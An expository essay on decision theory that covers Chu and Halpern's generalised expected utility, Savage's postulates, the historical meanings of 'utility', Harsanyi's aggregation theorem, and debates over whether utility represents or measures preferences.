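where Pl(E) is the plausibility of E. The operations have to obey very few laws. The order and grouping of the terms can't affect the ⊕-sum, and combining a utility with the plausibility of certainty must leave it unchanged, just as multiplying by 1 does. The relation on values must also rank utilities as the person does, so an option that leads to one outcome for sure is always ranked by that outcome's utility.

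Maximin fits the pattern as follows.

| | Ordinary expectation | Maximin |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility of an event | Its probability | 1 if it is possible, 0 if not |
| p ⊗ u | p × u | u if p is 1, infinity if p is 0 |
| x ⊕ y | x + y | The smaller of x and y |
| Higher value | Larger number | Larger number |

Suppose option A pays £200 on heads and £50 on tails, option B pays £110 either way, and utility equals pounds. Then

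A: (1 ⊗ 200) ⊕ (1 ⊗ 50) = min(200, 50) = 50

B: 1 ⊗ 110 = 110

so B ranks higher. The infinity keeps impossible results out of the calculation, because it is never the smaller of two values. In an ordinary expectation, multiplying by zero does the same job.

Sometimes only the comparison of values needs to change. Suppose someone thinks the chance of heads is either 0.3 or 0.6 and can't say which. We can calculate an ordinary expectation for each chance and treat the pair as the option's value, which gives (95, 140) for A and (110, 110) for B. If one option ranks above another only when its value is at least as high in both positions, neither A nor B ranks above the other. If we compare the smaller number in each pair, B ranks higher, by 110 to 95. This second rule is called maxmin expected utility, and it combines maximin with expected utility.

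Chu and Halpern use minimax regret to show that plausibilities don't have to track likelihood at all. They again use the minimum for ⊕, and define p ⊗ u as u − ln p. An event's plausibility depends on the best result that any available option offers in it. The best result on heads is £200, which is also the best overall, so heads gets plausibility 1. The best result on tails is £110, which is £90 less, so tails gets plausibility e^(−90), even if the coin is fair. A's value is then the smaller of 200 and 50 + 90, which is 140, and B's is 110, so A ranks higher. These values are £200 minus the regrets of £60 and £90 found earlier. Adding an option that pays £10 on heads and £190 on tails raises the plausibility of tails to e^(−10). A's value falls to 60 and B's stays at 110, so B now ranks higher. The new option has changed the "belief" about the coin without any new evidence about it.

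### Why every preference relation fits

Chu and Halpern prove that every preference relation on acts, in Savage's sense, has a generalised expected utility representation. The proof makes each act its own expected utility. Each outcome serves as its own utility and each event as its own plausibility. The ⊗ operation pairs an event with an outcome, and ⊕ merges the pairs into one list. For option A, this gives

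(heads ⊗ £200) ⊕ (tails ⊗ £50) = "£200 on heads, £50 on tails"

which is a complete description of A. The proof then counts one list as at least as high as another exactly when the person considers the first act at least as good as the second. If someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, the relation on the lists has the same circle in it. If they have no view about two acts, the two lists are not comparable.

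This resembles the redescription that labelled every outcome with its option, but generalised values don't have to be numbers, so it also covers circular preferences and the firm that puts avoiding bankruptcy before everything else. The firm's rule has a fairly natural representation, in which bankruptcy has the utility (−1, 0), every other final wealth of £x has the utility (0, x), and each position is averaged using ordinary probabilities. An option's value is then a pair of numbers, minus its chance of bankruptcy and its mean wealth. The firm compares options by the first number and uses the second only to break ties.

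The theorem depends on how finely we describe outcomes. In one of Chu and Halpern's examples, Alice owns a red umbrella and a blue one, both in good condition. If the only outcomes are getting wet and staying dry, the two umbrellas lead to the same outcome in every state, so every choice of operations gives them the same value. If Alice prefers the red one, we have to include the colour in the outcome.

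Fixing the arithmetic in advance doesn't make the theorem any more restrictive. For a given set of acts, Chu and Halpern construct a single set of operations and plausibilities that works for every preference relation, so only the utility function differs between people. But the utility of £50 is then the pair of £50 and the person's entire preference relation, so the utilities already contain the ranking of acts that the calculation is supposed to produce.

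### Restoring Savage's postulates

Adding restrictions makes the framework more informative. Savage's six postulates for acts with finitely many possible outcomes imply that a person maximises ordinary expected utility. Chu and Halpern match each postulate to a condition on the generalised sums.

| Savage's postulate | Condition on the generalised sums |
|---|---|
| P1: preferences are complete and transitive | The values of any two acts are comparable, and the comparisons are transitive |
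| P2: outcomes that two acts share don't affect their ranking (the sure-thing principle) | Replacing a term common to two sums with another common term never changes which sum is higher |
| P3: outcomes keep their ranking within any event that matters to the person | Changing the utility on such an event moves the sum in the same direction as the utility |
| P4: which event a person would rather bet on doesn't depend on the prize | The order of the two sums for the bets is the same for every pair of a better and a worse utility |
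| P5: the person isn't indifferent between all outcomes | At least one utility is strictly higher than another |
| P6: small enough events can't reverse a strict preference | We can split the sums finely enough that changing any one term to a given utility can't reverse their order |

Any set of the postulates holds exactly when the matching conditions do, so a theorist who wants to allow incomplete preferences can drop comparability and keep the rest. Most of the matches need technical assumptions, such as that dividing an event into parts doesn't change its contribution to a sum.

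Maximin violates the condition for P2, because the difference between two terms doesn't affect the minimum when a shared term is lower than both. An act that pays £200 on heads ties with one that pays £110 on heads if both pay £50 on tails, but ranks higher if both pay £300 on tails.

Some familiar laws of arithmetic don't restrict preferences by themselves. For example, Chu and Halpern show that every preference relation still has a representation if we require monotonicity, the law that adding the same value to both sides of a comparison preserves its direction. But monotonicity does restrict preferences if we can also subtract any value. We could then remove a shared term from two sums and add a different one to both without changing their order, as the sure-thing principle requires.

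Weng, in *Axiomatic Foundations for a Class of Generalized Expected Utility*, uses a narrower framework that takes plausibilities from a semiring, a system with addition and multiplication but not necessarily subtraction or division. There, axioms identical to those for expected utility imply a representation that Weng calls algebraic expected utility. These axioms therefore lead to ordinary expectation only if we also measure uncertainty by ordinary probability.

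### Representing a rule instead of one ordering

Representing a decision rule is harder than representing one ordering, because the representation must keep whatever tastes and beliefs the rule starts from. In their second paper, Chu and Halpern therefore have a choice only of the operations and the relation on values. (Maximin and minimax regret don't use beliefs, so for them we can choose the plausibilities too.)

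A rule has a representation of this strict kind exactly when it meets two conditions. When comparing options whose utilities do not vary from state to state, it must rank them by utility. It must also be "uniform", meaning that it treats two options alike if they give the same utilities with the same plausibilities.

Choquet expected utility, a rule for beliefs that don't add up like probabilities, isn't uniform. It has the same form as Buchak's risk-weighted formula, but replaces r(Pᵢ) with the person's belief that they will get xᵢ or something better. Chu and Halpern's example has three states, which we can picture as a race won by horse 1, horse 2 or horse 3. Someone is sure that horse 1 or horse 2 will win but has no idea which. They give a belief of 1 to any event that includes both the state where horse 1 wins and the state where horse 2 wins, and 0 to every other event.

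| | Horse 1 wins | Horse 2 wins | Horse 3 wins | Choquet score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First option | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Second option | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The second option scores higher because this person is sure of getting at least 2 from it. But a generalised sum takes each utility separately, and the beliefs in getting exactly 1, exactly 2 and exactly 3 are all zero under both options. The two sums therefore have the same terms and must be equal, whatever operations are used. Chu and Halpern don't find uniformity very compelling in a case like this, where the beliefs about single results leave out something relevant. *Generalized Expected Utility as a Universal Decision Rule* (Fargier and Pomeret-Coquot, 2024) extends the framework to cover the Choquet rule.

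Buchak's own rule doesn't have this problem if the beliefs are ordinary probabilities, since we can find the chance of "xᵢ or better" by adding the chances of the individual results. Chu and Halpern say their framework can represent rank-dependent utility, the formally identical rule for known probabilities. In their general construction, ⊗ turns a probability of 0.3 and a utility of 5 into the pair (0.3, 5). ⊕ only collects these pairs into a list, so the relation on values has to rank the lists by Buchak's formula.

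A looser, "ordinal" representation has to preserve only which outcomes are better and which events are more plausible. We can then label each plausibility with its event and each utility with its outcome. The labels don't change the order of the outcomes or events, but they allow the sums for the two bets on the horses to differ.

Chu and Halpern prove that a rule has an ordinal representation exactly when it "weakly respects utility": if each of two options has one outcome whatever the state, the rule must rank them by the utilities of those outcomes. The condition is necessary because generalised expected utility always ranks such options this way. It is sufficient because, with the labels attached, each sum describes its option completely, so the relation on values can be defined to match the rule's ranking.

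A satisficing rule, which treats all results above some threshold as equally good, fails even this weak condition. Suppose someone's utility equals the amount in pounds, and the rule ranks options by the chance that utility is at least 100. A certain £110 and a certain £200 then tie, although £200 has the higher utility. The debtor who aims to have £100 by Friday would order options the same way. That ordering has an ordinary expected-value representation, but the rule doesn't have even an ordinal representation in the generalised framework. We may say that the debtor cares only about reaching £100, whereas someone using the satisficing rule is already assumed to prefer £200 to £110.

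### What the generality is worth

A form that fits every preference relation can't tell anyone what to choose. Chu and Halpern accept this and call it "a feature, not a bug". They don't want to exclude any preferences at the outset, because they want to compare rules, including rules that describe how people actually choose. They also have software designers in mind. A program that acts for someone may have to work with a set of probabilities, or with tastes expressed in words like "terrific" and "terrible". Its designer could pick suitable operations and then impose only the postulates that seem reasonable.

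This defends the framework well, but it gives the universal theorem a modest role. Chu and Halpern acknowledge that a representation is compact only if we can describe its operations and its relation on values compactly. "Take the minimum" is a short instruction, and we can also use it to rank options nobody has considered yet. The relation in the universal proof is a copy of the person's preferences, so we can't extend it to a new option without asking how the person ranks that option.

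The theorem also doesn't show that every rule maximises an ordinary expected value. No fixed function u represents maximin under ordinary addition and multiplication. Its generalised representation takes a minimum, such as min(50, 200) = 50, rather than an average. The resulting numbers also contain less information. The gaps between von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities reflect which gambles a person would accept, whereas maximin gives the same ranking if we square every positive utility. When preferences form a cycle, each option has a lower generalised expected utility than some other option, so there is no maximum.

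## The view that utility is only a number that represents preferences

If some function of the outcome fits a person's preferences over lotteries, many economists call it a utility function, whatever the person's reasons for those preferences. For them, a utility is only a number that is higher for things the person prefers. On this view, the debtor who needs £100 by Friday and an investor who ranks options by geometric mean both have utility functions, but this implies nothing about what either of them enjoys. People resist this view mainly because earlier writers used "utility" for something people feel or benefit from.

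### How the word changed its meaning

Broome (1991) points out in *Utility* that "utility" means usefulness in plain English. Bernoulli wrote in Latin and called the quantity he averaged *emolumentum*, which his English translator rendered as "utility" in 1954. In *Lessons from economics*, Broome says he thinks "good", "benefit" or "wellbeing" would have been closer.

The Geneva mathematician Gabriel Cramer had worked out a similar theory by 1728, and Bernoulli printed part of his letter about it. Both men valued a version of the St Petersburg gamble, in which the prize starts at 1 ducat and doubles each time a coin lands tails, until the first heads. The mean prize is infinite, yet no reasonable person would give 20 ducats to play. Cramer supposed that satisfaction grows with the square root of money, so that 40 million ducats give twice as much satisfaction as 10 million. He calculated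 that losing about 2.9 ducats would cause as much pain as the average pleasure expected from the winnings. He called the average satisfaction a "moral expectation", as opposed to the mathematical expectation of the money itself. Under Bernoulli's logarithm, the game is worth 2 ducats to someone who owns nothing and about 6 to someone who owns 1,000.

The philosopher Jeremy Bentham used "utility" to mean an object's tendency to produce benefit, advantage, pleasure, good or happiness, all of which he treated as the same thing. In the 1870s, the economist William Stanley Jevons used the word for the balance of pleasure over pain in a person's life. According to the economist John Harsanyi in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, Jevons tried to explain economic behaviour as an attempt to maximise this balance.

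In the early twentieth century, economists such as Vilfredo Pareto argued that only choices give utility a secure foundation, as *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* explains. Someone who takes tea instead of coffee shows that they rank tea higher, but not by how much. In the consumer theory that followed, utility became "ordinal", meaning that only the order of the numbers matters. Tea could score 2 and coffee 1, or tea 500 and coffee −27. Baccelli and Mongin (2016) link economists' lasting reluctance to accept a richer concept of utility to their belief that choices are the main kind of data. But averaging ordinal numbers makes no sense, so expected utility theory no longer had a quantity to average.

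In 1944 von Neumann and Morgenstern defined utility by considering choices between lotteries as well as between certain outcomes. They wrote that they had practically defined it as "that thing for which the calculus of mathematical expectations is legitimate". Bernoulli had started from the benefit that money brings and proposed averaging it, whereas they started from preferences and gave the name "utility" to any function whose average ranks the lotteries in order of preference.

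The economist Daniel Ellsberg argued in *Classic and Current Notions of "Measurable Utility"* (1954) that two different ideas now shared one name. Earlier economists had wanted to measure, partly by introspection, the satisfaction people get from things they have for certain. Von Neumann and Morgenstern derived their numbers from choices between gambles, and the two methods need not agree. Fishburn (1989), in *Retrospective on the Utility Theory of von Neumann and Morgenstern*, reexamined their remarks on utility partly because misleading statements about the theory were still appearing.

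### Ranking outcomes and recording choices under risk

In *Why "Should" Statisticians and Businessmen Maximize "Moral Expectation"?*, the economist Jacob Marschak (1951) starts with an ordering of the possible outcomes and gives higher numbers, which he calls utilities, to better ones. Since the outcome depends on chance, its utility is a random variable, whose mean he calls the moral expectation. He takes this phrase from Cramer but does not define utility as pleasure. He compares asking whether people should maximise this mean to asking why a builder should multiply a room's length by its width, instead of adding them, to find the floor area. He thinks both questions belong to logic, not psychology.

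As with the umbrella, ranking the outcomes doesn't settle the choice. In Marschak's example, someone chooses between $0 for certain and an even chance of losing or winning $1. The table gives three functions that rank the three sums in the same order.

| Function | −$1 | $0 | $1 | Mean for the gamble | Mean for a certain $0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u | −2 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| v = 1 + 2u | −3 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
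| w | −1 | 0 | 2 | 0.5 | 0 |

Maximising the mean of u or v leads someone to keep the $0, but maximising the mean of w leads them to gamble. So "maximise moral expectation" gives consistent advice only if the functions we allow differ only in their zero and unit.

A measure of satisfaction could also be the wrong function for choices under risk even if the differences between its numbers are meaningful. Buchak's character Bob gets as much satisfaction from a second $50 as from the first, but he is cautious. Suppose his preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and he finds a certain $50 exactly as good as a 0.7 chance of $100. We can then compare three sets of numbers.

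| | $0 | $50 | $100 | Mean for a 0.6 chance of $100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinal utility | 0 | 1 | 10 | 6 |
| Bob's satisfaction | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Bob's von Neumann–Morgenstern utility | 0 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.6 |

All three rows rank the sums of money correctly. The first two wrongly imply that Bob would prefer a 0.6 chance of $100 to a certain $50, because their means for the gamble are higher than their numbers for $50. Only the last row gives his actual preference. It was never meant to record his satisfaction, and it does so no better than the second row. The economist William Baumol went further in a 1958 passage quoted on the website Econlib, writing that in the older economists' sense, von Neumann and Morgenstern's index was "just an ordinal measure".

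### What people hear in the word

A utility function can represent preferences whatever they are based on. Maximising it therefore doesn't have to mean seeking pleasure, although readers who associate utility with Bentham may think it does. Harsanyi accepts that pleasure-seeking would be a poor account of what people want. They want real success and respect, not the illusion of them, even one that feels exactly the same. Sometimes the pleasure also depends on the desire, as when fans enjoy their team's victory because they wanted the team to win. Marschak makes a similar point about business. Power, social position and reputation aren't quantities, but we can assign utilities to outcomes that include them as long as someone can rank those outcomes.

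Maximising your own utility also need not be selfish. The utility is your own only in the sense that your preferences determine the numbers, and you can have preferences about other people. As Harsanyi says, parents who make great sacrifices for their children presumably act mainly for the children's happiness, more than for their own. If they would rather pay for a child's education than buy a car, the education has the higher utility for them, but this doesn't make the sacrifice self-interested. We therefore can't tell whether people are selfish just from knowing that they maximise utility in this sense. An economist who wants to assume selfishness has to add that people care only about what they receive.

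The gaps between utilities don't measure strength of desire, though the mistake of reading them that way is harder to avoid. Bob's utility rises by 0.7 for the first $50 and by 0.3 for the second, but it doesn't follow that he wants the first more than twice as much. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa listed this inference as a common fallacy in their textbook *Games and Decisions* (1957). The numbers came from Bob's choices between lotteries, and he was never asked to compare one improvement with another. They show only that he would give up a certain $50 for a chance of $100, with nothing otherwise, if that chance was above 0.7.

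Another fallacy on their list is to count caution twice. Bob is cautious and finds a certain $50 and a 0.7 chance of $100 equally good, so both have an expected utility of 0.7 for him. Someone who thinks of utility as satisfaction might say that he should prefer the $50 because it offers the same average utility with less risk, but the $50's utility of 0.7 already reflects his caution.

This is also why a concave utility function, whose slope falls as wealth rises, doesn't have to mean diminishing satisfaction. *VNM expected utility theory* describes someone who won't risk $100 for a 10% chance of $1,000. That choice means only that the utility of $100 is higher than 10% of the utility of $1,000 plus 90% of the utility of $0. Extra money may matter less and less to this person, or they may dislike putting what they value at risk, or both. Broome uses the name "Bernoulli's Hypothesis" for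 the assumption that only the average of a person's good matters, and not the risk to it. He finds it unattractive. If a day's goodness consisted of the hours spent on philosophy, the hypothesis would make one certain hour as good as an even chance of two hours or none, but it is at least plausible that the certain hour is better. Expected utility theory allows for this, because utility can be a concave function of good, just as it can be of money.

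The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem implies only that a suitable utility function exists, not that people calculate with it before they choose. Wikipedia's *Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility theorem* (2010) notes that the theorem doesn't attribute to anyone a "conscious desire" to maximise the function. The philosopher Johanna Thoma likewise describes the theory's requirement as maximising expected utility or acting as if one did. Many preferences don't come from deliberation. Harsanyi mentions people who dislike a stranger whose accent reminds them of a bad teacher. Such preferences could still satisfy the axioms, and a utility function would then represent them as well as any others. Whether people's preferences do satisfy the axioms is a separate question. Marschak says he is comparing sets of norms, not claiming that anyone follows them.

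Only the zero and unit of a utility scale are invented. Once those are chosen, Bob's preferences fix his utility of 0.7 for $50. Even so, utility can sound like a matter of arbitrary taste, or like something theorists make up. Ben Lynn, in *Daniel Bernoulli's Utility*, calls economists' utility "a magic number that tells us how to live our lives", and prefers to treat the logarithm of wealth as a measure of the power of money.

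Preferences can also reflect circumstances as well as tastes. Marschak considers a firm that goes bankrupt if its profit falls to some level K or below. He gives bankruptcy a fixed negative utility and sets the utility of any higher profit equal to the profit itself. The kink in this function comes from the size of the firm's reserves, not from anyone's liking for money. Preferences can also be mistaken. Harsanyi imagines a pneumonia patient, Ron, who wants drug B because he wrongly believes that it works better than drug A. For welfare economics and ethics, Harsanyi would define Ron's utility by the preferences he would have if he knew the medical facts, which gives A the higher number. To predict what Ron will ask for, however, economists need a function that ranks B higher. "Utility represents preferences" is therefore incomplete as a definition until we say which preferences we mean.

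### Choosing something because it has more utility

If utility is defined by preference, an option has a higher utility because the person prefers it. The common claim that someone chose an option because it had more utility therefore gets the explanation backwards, and Luce and Raiffa also list it as a fallacy. Harsanyi says that preferences explain economic behaviour, and that economists could restate their theories without mentioning utility, although less conveniently.

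Utilities that we derive from some choices can still predict others. We found Bob's utility for $50 by comparing it with a chance of $100. Suppose we now offer him either a 0.8 chance of $50 or a 0.55 chance of $100. The expected utilities are 0.56 and 0.55, so he will take the first if he obeys the axioms. It would be informative to say that we expected this choice because it has the higher expected utility, but that gives our reason for the prediction, not Bob's reason for the choice.

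How much preferences explain depends on what they are. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some economists identify preferences with choices or dispositions to choose, while many philosophers regard them as judgements about which option is better. Bob's judgement that the first gamble is better can explain why he takes it, but a mere disposition to take it explains little. The view that utility only represents preferences is compatible with both accounts.

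### Adding utilities across people

So far, economists could replace "utility" with a neutral term such as "choice index" and lose nothing. The name starts to matter when they add up different people's numbers and call the total the welfare of a society.

In 1955 Harsanyi proved a theorem that seems to justify such sums. Broome restates its premises in terms of what is better for people instead of what they prefer. Here a lottery gives chances of various outcomes for the whole society.

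1. For each person, the ranking of lotteries by how good they are for that person satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory.
2. The ranking of lotteries by how good they are overall satisfies these axioms too.
3. If two lotteries are equally good for everyone, they are equally good overall. If one is better for someone and at least as good for everyone else, it is better overall.

It follows that the overall ranking has an expected-value representation that is the sum of the individuals' utility functions. The third premise implies that a lottery's overall score depends only on the list of people's expected utilities. If we mix two lotteries evenly, each person's expected utility is the average of its values under the two lotteries, and by the second premise the same is true of the overall score. A score that always averages in this way must be a weighted sum of the individual utilities,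 apart from an added constant. We can remove the weights by changing the unit of each person's utility.

Harsanyi took this as an argument for utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the most total wellbeing. Amartya Sen objected in the 1970s that the theorem adds up von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, which might not measure wellbeing. Suppose we have an independent measure of wellbeing, and each person's utility is the square root of their wellbeing on that measure.

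| Wellbeing of two people | Total wellbeing | Sum of utilities |
|---|---|---|
| 16 and 0 | 16 | 4 + 0 = 4 |
| 9 and 4 | 13 | 3 + 2 = 5 |

Harsanyi's sum ranks the second distribution higher, although it contains less wellbeing. The sum gives extra weight to gains for the worse off, as the view called prioritarianism requires. The same square root also applies to risk, so each person ranks a wellbeing of 4 for certain equally with an even chance of 16 or 0. Likewise, the sum ranks two people at 4 equally with one at 16 and one at 0. Harsanyi's theorem therefore links the badness of inequality to the badness of risk, which Broome calls "remarkable and surprising".

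John Weymark reviewed the debate in 1991 and sided with Sen, arguing that even whether we add utilities depends on which scale we choose. Kenneth Arrow had made the same point about individuals in 1951. We could replace a person's utility with its square and say that they maximise the expected square root of the squared number. Their choices would be the same, but the overall ranking would then be a sum of square roots. Since the theorem concerns rankings, we can't use it to determine which of these scales measures welfare. Arrow added that if we treated von Neumann and Morgenstern's scale as a measure of welfare, the distribution of income would depend on people's "tastes for gambling", which is a strange basis for deciding who gets what when no risk is involved.

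Harsanyi answered in 1975 that a von Neumann–Morgenstern function represents more than attitudes to risk. "As its name shows", he wrote, it is a utility function, and so it indicates how much subjective importance a person gives to various goals. Broome thinks this argument confuses two meanings of "utility", because economists had defined it as a representation of preferences and Harsanyi read an older meaning back into it. Broome therefore advises against ever using "utility" for a person's good, since the words "good" and "wellbeing" are available.

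We also can't compare how much different people benefit using only the numbers that represent each person's preferences. Suppose that, in the Stanford Encyclopedia's holiday example, Carla and Dan both give Amsterdam a utility of 0, Bangkok 0.75 and Cardiff 1, and that one of them can go to Cardiff and the other to Bangkok. The total is 1.75 whoever gets Cardiff. If we multiply Carla's numbers by 10, they represent her preferences just as well, but the total is now 10.75 if she gets Cardiff and 8.5 if Dan does. One of them might love Cardiff and the other merely dislike it less than the alternatives, and their preferences between lotteries wouldn't show this difference. Harsanyi's own method was to imagine having the other person's tastes and skills. To compare his benefit from a new car with a friend's from a new sailboat, he would ask how much he would gain from the boat if he had taken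 up sailing and were as expert as the friend.

Broome thinks Harsanyi had a better argument available. We need an account of what makes one difference in wellbeing larger than another, and a natural answer is that the larger difference counts for more when we weigh the two against each other. If a middling outcome for certain is better for someone than an even chance of a good or a bad one, then the possible loss counts for more than the possible gain, and differences in utility match these weights exactly. This argument is weak on its own, since the gamble might be worse simply because risk to wellbeing is bad. But by Harsanyi's theorem, the same utilities also determine how gains to one person weigh against losses to another, which gives them a much stronger claim to measure wellbeing.

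Prioritarians can still reject that measure, but then they have to provide another, because the square roots in the table mean nothing without an independent scale of wellbeing. On Diamond's view of the kidney case, tossing a coin can be better than giving the kidney directly to either patient. Someone who accepts this view can instead deny the second premise, and with it the claim that overall goodness is a sum of utilities.

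## The view that utility must measure something real

Realists about utility think the word should refer to something in a person's mind that helps to explain their preferences, such as how strongly they want each outcome. They hold that a formula can fit someone's preferences without describing how those preferences arose. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, give the example of a cash machine, which we could represent as a human teller with a tireless work ethic even though it isn't one. Similarly, a proof that we can represent someone as maximising expected utility doesn't show that they hold the beliefs and values in the formula, or that they combine them by taking an expectation.

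They also imagine that Sherlock Holmes, who maximises expected utility, is struck on the head. The blow gives him the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but does not change his preferences between actions. Holmes now wants to put Irene Adler in danger and knows how to do it, yet he still prefers a plan that keeps her safe. The theorem uses only preferences, so it gives the same probabilities and utilities as before the blow, and these no longer match his beliefs and desires. The reply that nobody could be in such a state is a further claim about how minds work, and it needs its own evidence.

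### Four representations of the same preferences

In 2000 the philosopher Lyle Zynda described a rival representation for anyone whose preferences maximise expected utility. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* presents it with simple numbers. We replace the person's probability p for each event with

c = 9p + 1.

A certain event then gets 10 and an impossible one gets 1. These numbers aren't probabilities, and they don't add up as probabilities do. With a fair coin, heads and tails get 5.5 each, which makes 11, but "heads or tails" gets 10. We therefore have to change the rule for combining beliefs and utilities as well. For each event, we multiply the outcome's utility u by c and then subtract u:

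cu − u = (9p + 1)u − u = 9pu.

The total over all the events is nine times the expected utility, so the options keep their order.

Suppose someone's utilities for £50, £110 and £200 are 0, 0.57 and 1. Option A pays £200 on heads and £50 on tails, and option B pays £110 either way. Expected utility and Zynda's rule both rank B higher. The expected utilities are 0.5 for A and 0.57 for B, and the scores under Zynda's rule are 5.5 × 1 − 1 = 4.5 for A and 10 × 0.57 − 0.57 = 5.13 for B.

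Zynda's construction leaves the utilities alone. Richard Pettigrew's blog post *Buchak on risk and rationality II* discusses a variant that rescales them too. Its rule squares every belief and every utility before multiplying, so an option's score is

p₁²u₁² + p₂²u₂² + …

If someone satisfies Savage's axioms, we can fit the squared rule to their preferences by replacing their ordinary probabilities and utilities with the square roots, provided we set the zero of utility low enough that no utility is negative. Pettigrew concludes that Savage's theorem is "agnostic" between the two rules. But the rules imply different things about what the person values. Going from £50 to £110 adds about a third more utility than going from £110 to £200 under the ordinary rule (0.57 against 0.43), but about three times as much under the squared rule (0.755 against 0.245).

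A third rival keeps ordinary probabilities and the ordinary expectation, but makes the utility of money depend on how the coin lands. Suppose the person thinks heads has a probability of 0.8. We can cancel the effect of this belief by multiplying all utilities on heads by 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and all utilities on tails by 0.5/0.2 = 2.5.

| | Ordinary | Zynda's rule | Squared rule | Utility depends on the coin |
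|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in heads | 0.5 | 5.5 | 0.707 | 0.8 |
| Belief in tails | 0.5 | 5.5 | 0.707 | 0.2 |
| Utility of £110 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.755 | 0.36 on heads, 1.43 on tails |
| Utility of £200 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.625 on heads, 2.5 on tails |
| Score of A | 0.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Score of B | 0.57 | 5.13 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

All four representations also rank every other pair of bets on the coin the same way, so we can't find out which representation is right by offering the person more of these bets.

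### Whether uniqueness settles the matter

Elliott (2017), in *Probabilism, Representation Theorems, and Whether Deliberation Crowds Out Prediction*, explains that a uniqueness result holds only relative to a decision rule and to assumptions about the functions the rule uses. Savage's theorem leaves only the zero and unit of utility open, but it assumes that the rule is ordinary expectation, that beliefs are probabilities, and that an outcome has the same utility in every state. Each rival drops at least one of these assumptions, so the theorem's uniqueness clause does not exclude it.

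Another response is that the rivals describe the same state of mind in different units. The philosopher Alan Hájek considered this response to Zynda's example and gave what he called a "flat-footed" reply, that a function which breaks the laws of probability isn't a probability function. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* objects that this matters only if a person's beliefs have just one correct numerical description, and few other quantities do. When we measure rods in metres, the length of two rods laid end to end is the sum of their lengths. We could describe the same lengths by recording each rod as 10 to the power of its length, and then we would multiply instead of adding. Rods of 2 and 3 metres would get 100 and 1,000, and the two together would get 100,000.

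The paper proposes a test for whether two theories differ only in notation. One fixed formula for beliefs and another for utilities must convert every combination of beliefs and utilities in the first theory into a combination in the second that produces the same preferences. Zynda's rule passes, with 9p + 1 as the formula for beliefs, and the squared rule also passes, provided that no utility is negative. But no fixed formula can turn 0.57 into both 0.36 and 1.43, so the person in the last column of the table, who thinks heads is likely and cares more about money if the coin lands tails, has a different psychology from someone who thinks the coin is fair.

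Zynda's example therefore threatens the ordinary representation less than it first seems to, but we still can't use the theorem to identify a person's state of mind. Even a rival that passes the test might be more than a rewriting. Suppose we ask two people with the same preferences how much each increase in money matters to them. One says the first increase matters about a third more than the second, and the other says it matters three times as much. If both are right about themselves, 0.57 measures how much the first person values £110, and 0.755 measures how much the other does. They must turn their values into preferences in different ways, which we learned by asking them, not from their choices.

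### Using the theorem to define utility

Some philosophers want to use the theorem to explain what belief and utility are. They would say that a person's utilities are the numbers the theorem gives, which would make utility as respectable as preference. Meacham and Weisberg object that equating utilities with these numbers must be either a factual claim about people or a definition. They argue that the factual claim lacks support and that the definition is uninteresting.

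As a description of actual people, the view conflicts with how they behave. Some drivers go three miles further for petrol that is 10 cents a gallon cheaper, although the extra driving costs more than they save. Many people would cross town to save $10 on $50 worth of groceries, but not on a $2,295 computer. The Allais choices break the independence axiom, and other experiments have found preferences that seem to break transitivity. A theorist could explain all of this away by supposing that people love a bargain, or that every passing impulse changes their utilities. Utility would then be only what remains of preference once belief is taken out, so it would hardly be surprising that people maximise it.

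A weaker claim is that the theorem's numbers are approximately right. Meacham and Weisberg reply that rival theories such as rank-dependent utility predict choices better without being more detailed. We already knew the things the ordinary theory gets roughly right, such as that people tend to stake more on what they are more confident of. An even weaker claim is that the numbers would be right for someone whose preferences satisfied the axioms. Nobody has met such a person, so no experiment contradicts or supports this claim. It is like claiming that perfect utilitarians would have no bodily desires, when they might instead have the willpower to resist them.

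If "utility" instead means the number from the theorem, people who break the axioms have no utilities, and everyone else maximises expected utility automatically. Telling people to maximise it would therefore be pointless. Telling them to acquire utilities by obeying the axioms wouldn't help them choose, since every option maximises expected utility for some choice of probabilities and utilities.

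### Using the theorem to justify maximising expected utility

The theorem also appears in a popular argument about how people ought to choose, which Meacham and Weisberg point out is invalid. The argument is that rational people maximise expected utility, because rational preferences satisfy the axioms and anyone whose preferences satisfy them can be represented as maximising expected utility. Suppose that, given what Jones believes and wants, drinking the whisky in front of him has the highest expected utility, but he prefers to pour it down the sink. Suppose also that all his preferences match those of some puritan who maximises expected utility. Jones's preferences then satisfy the axioms, so the argument gives no reason to call him irrational, although he is acting against his own desires.

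The conclusion also requires the premise that whenever such a representation exists, it correctly describes the person's beliefs and utilities. The same dilemma applies to this premise. The more cautious conclusion that people should act as if they maximised expected utility does follow, but it only repeats the premise that their preferences should satisfy the axioms, so the theorem adds nothing to the case for it.

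The philosopher David Christensen tried to do without the extra premise. He proposed that if someone is more confident of rain than of snow, they ought to prefer winning a prize if it rains to winning the same prize if it snows. He hoped to show that only probabilities could satisfy this norm. But Meacham and Weisberg note that any numbers that order the events correctly will satisfy it. For example, the formula 1/(1 − p) − 2 orders events exactly as their probabilities do, but the numbers it gives aren't probabilities, since it turns 0.5 into 0 and 0.9 into 8.

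### Replies to the realist

Zynda allowed that simplicity, among other considerations, might single out the ordinary representation as the true one. Multiplying and adding is simpler than converting each probability and then correcting for the conversion. But if two representations differ only in notation, choosing the simpler one is like choosing metres over feet, and we learn nothing more about the person. If they describe different states of mind, the simpler one may be wrong. For example, someone might rather win £1,000 if they fall ill next year than if they stay well. If money is worth the same to them in every state, as Savage assumed, they must think illness more likely than health. But they may just expect to need the money more if they are ill.

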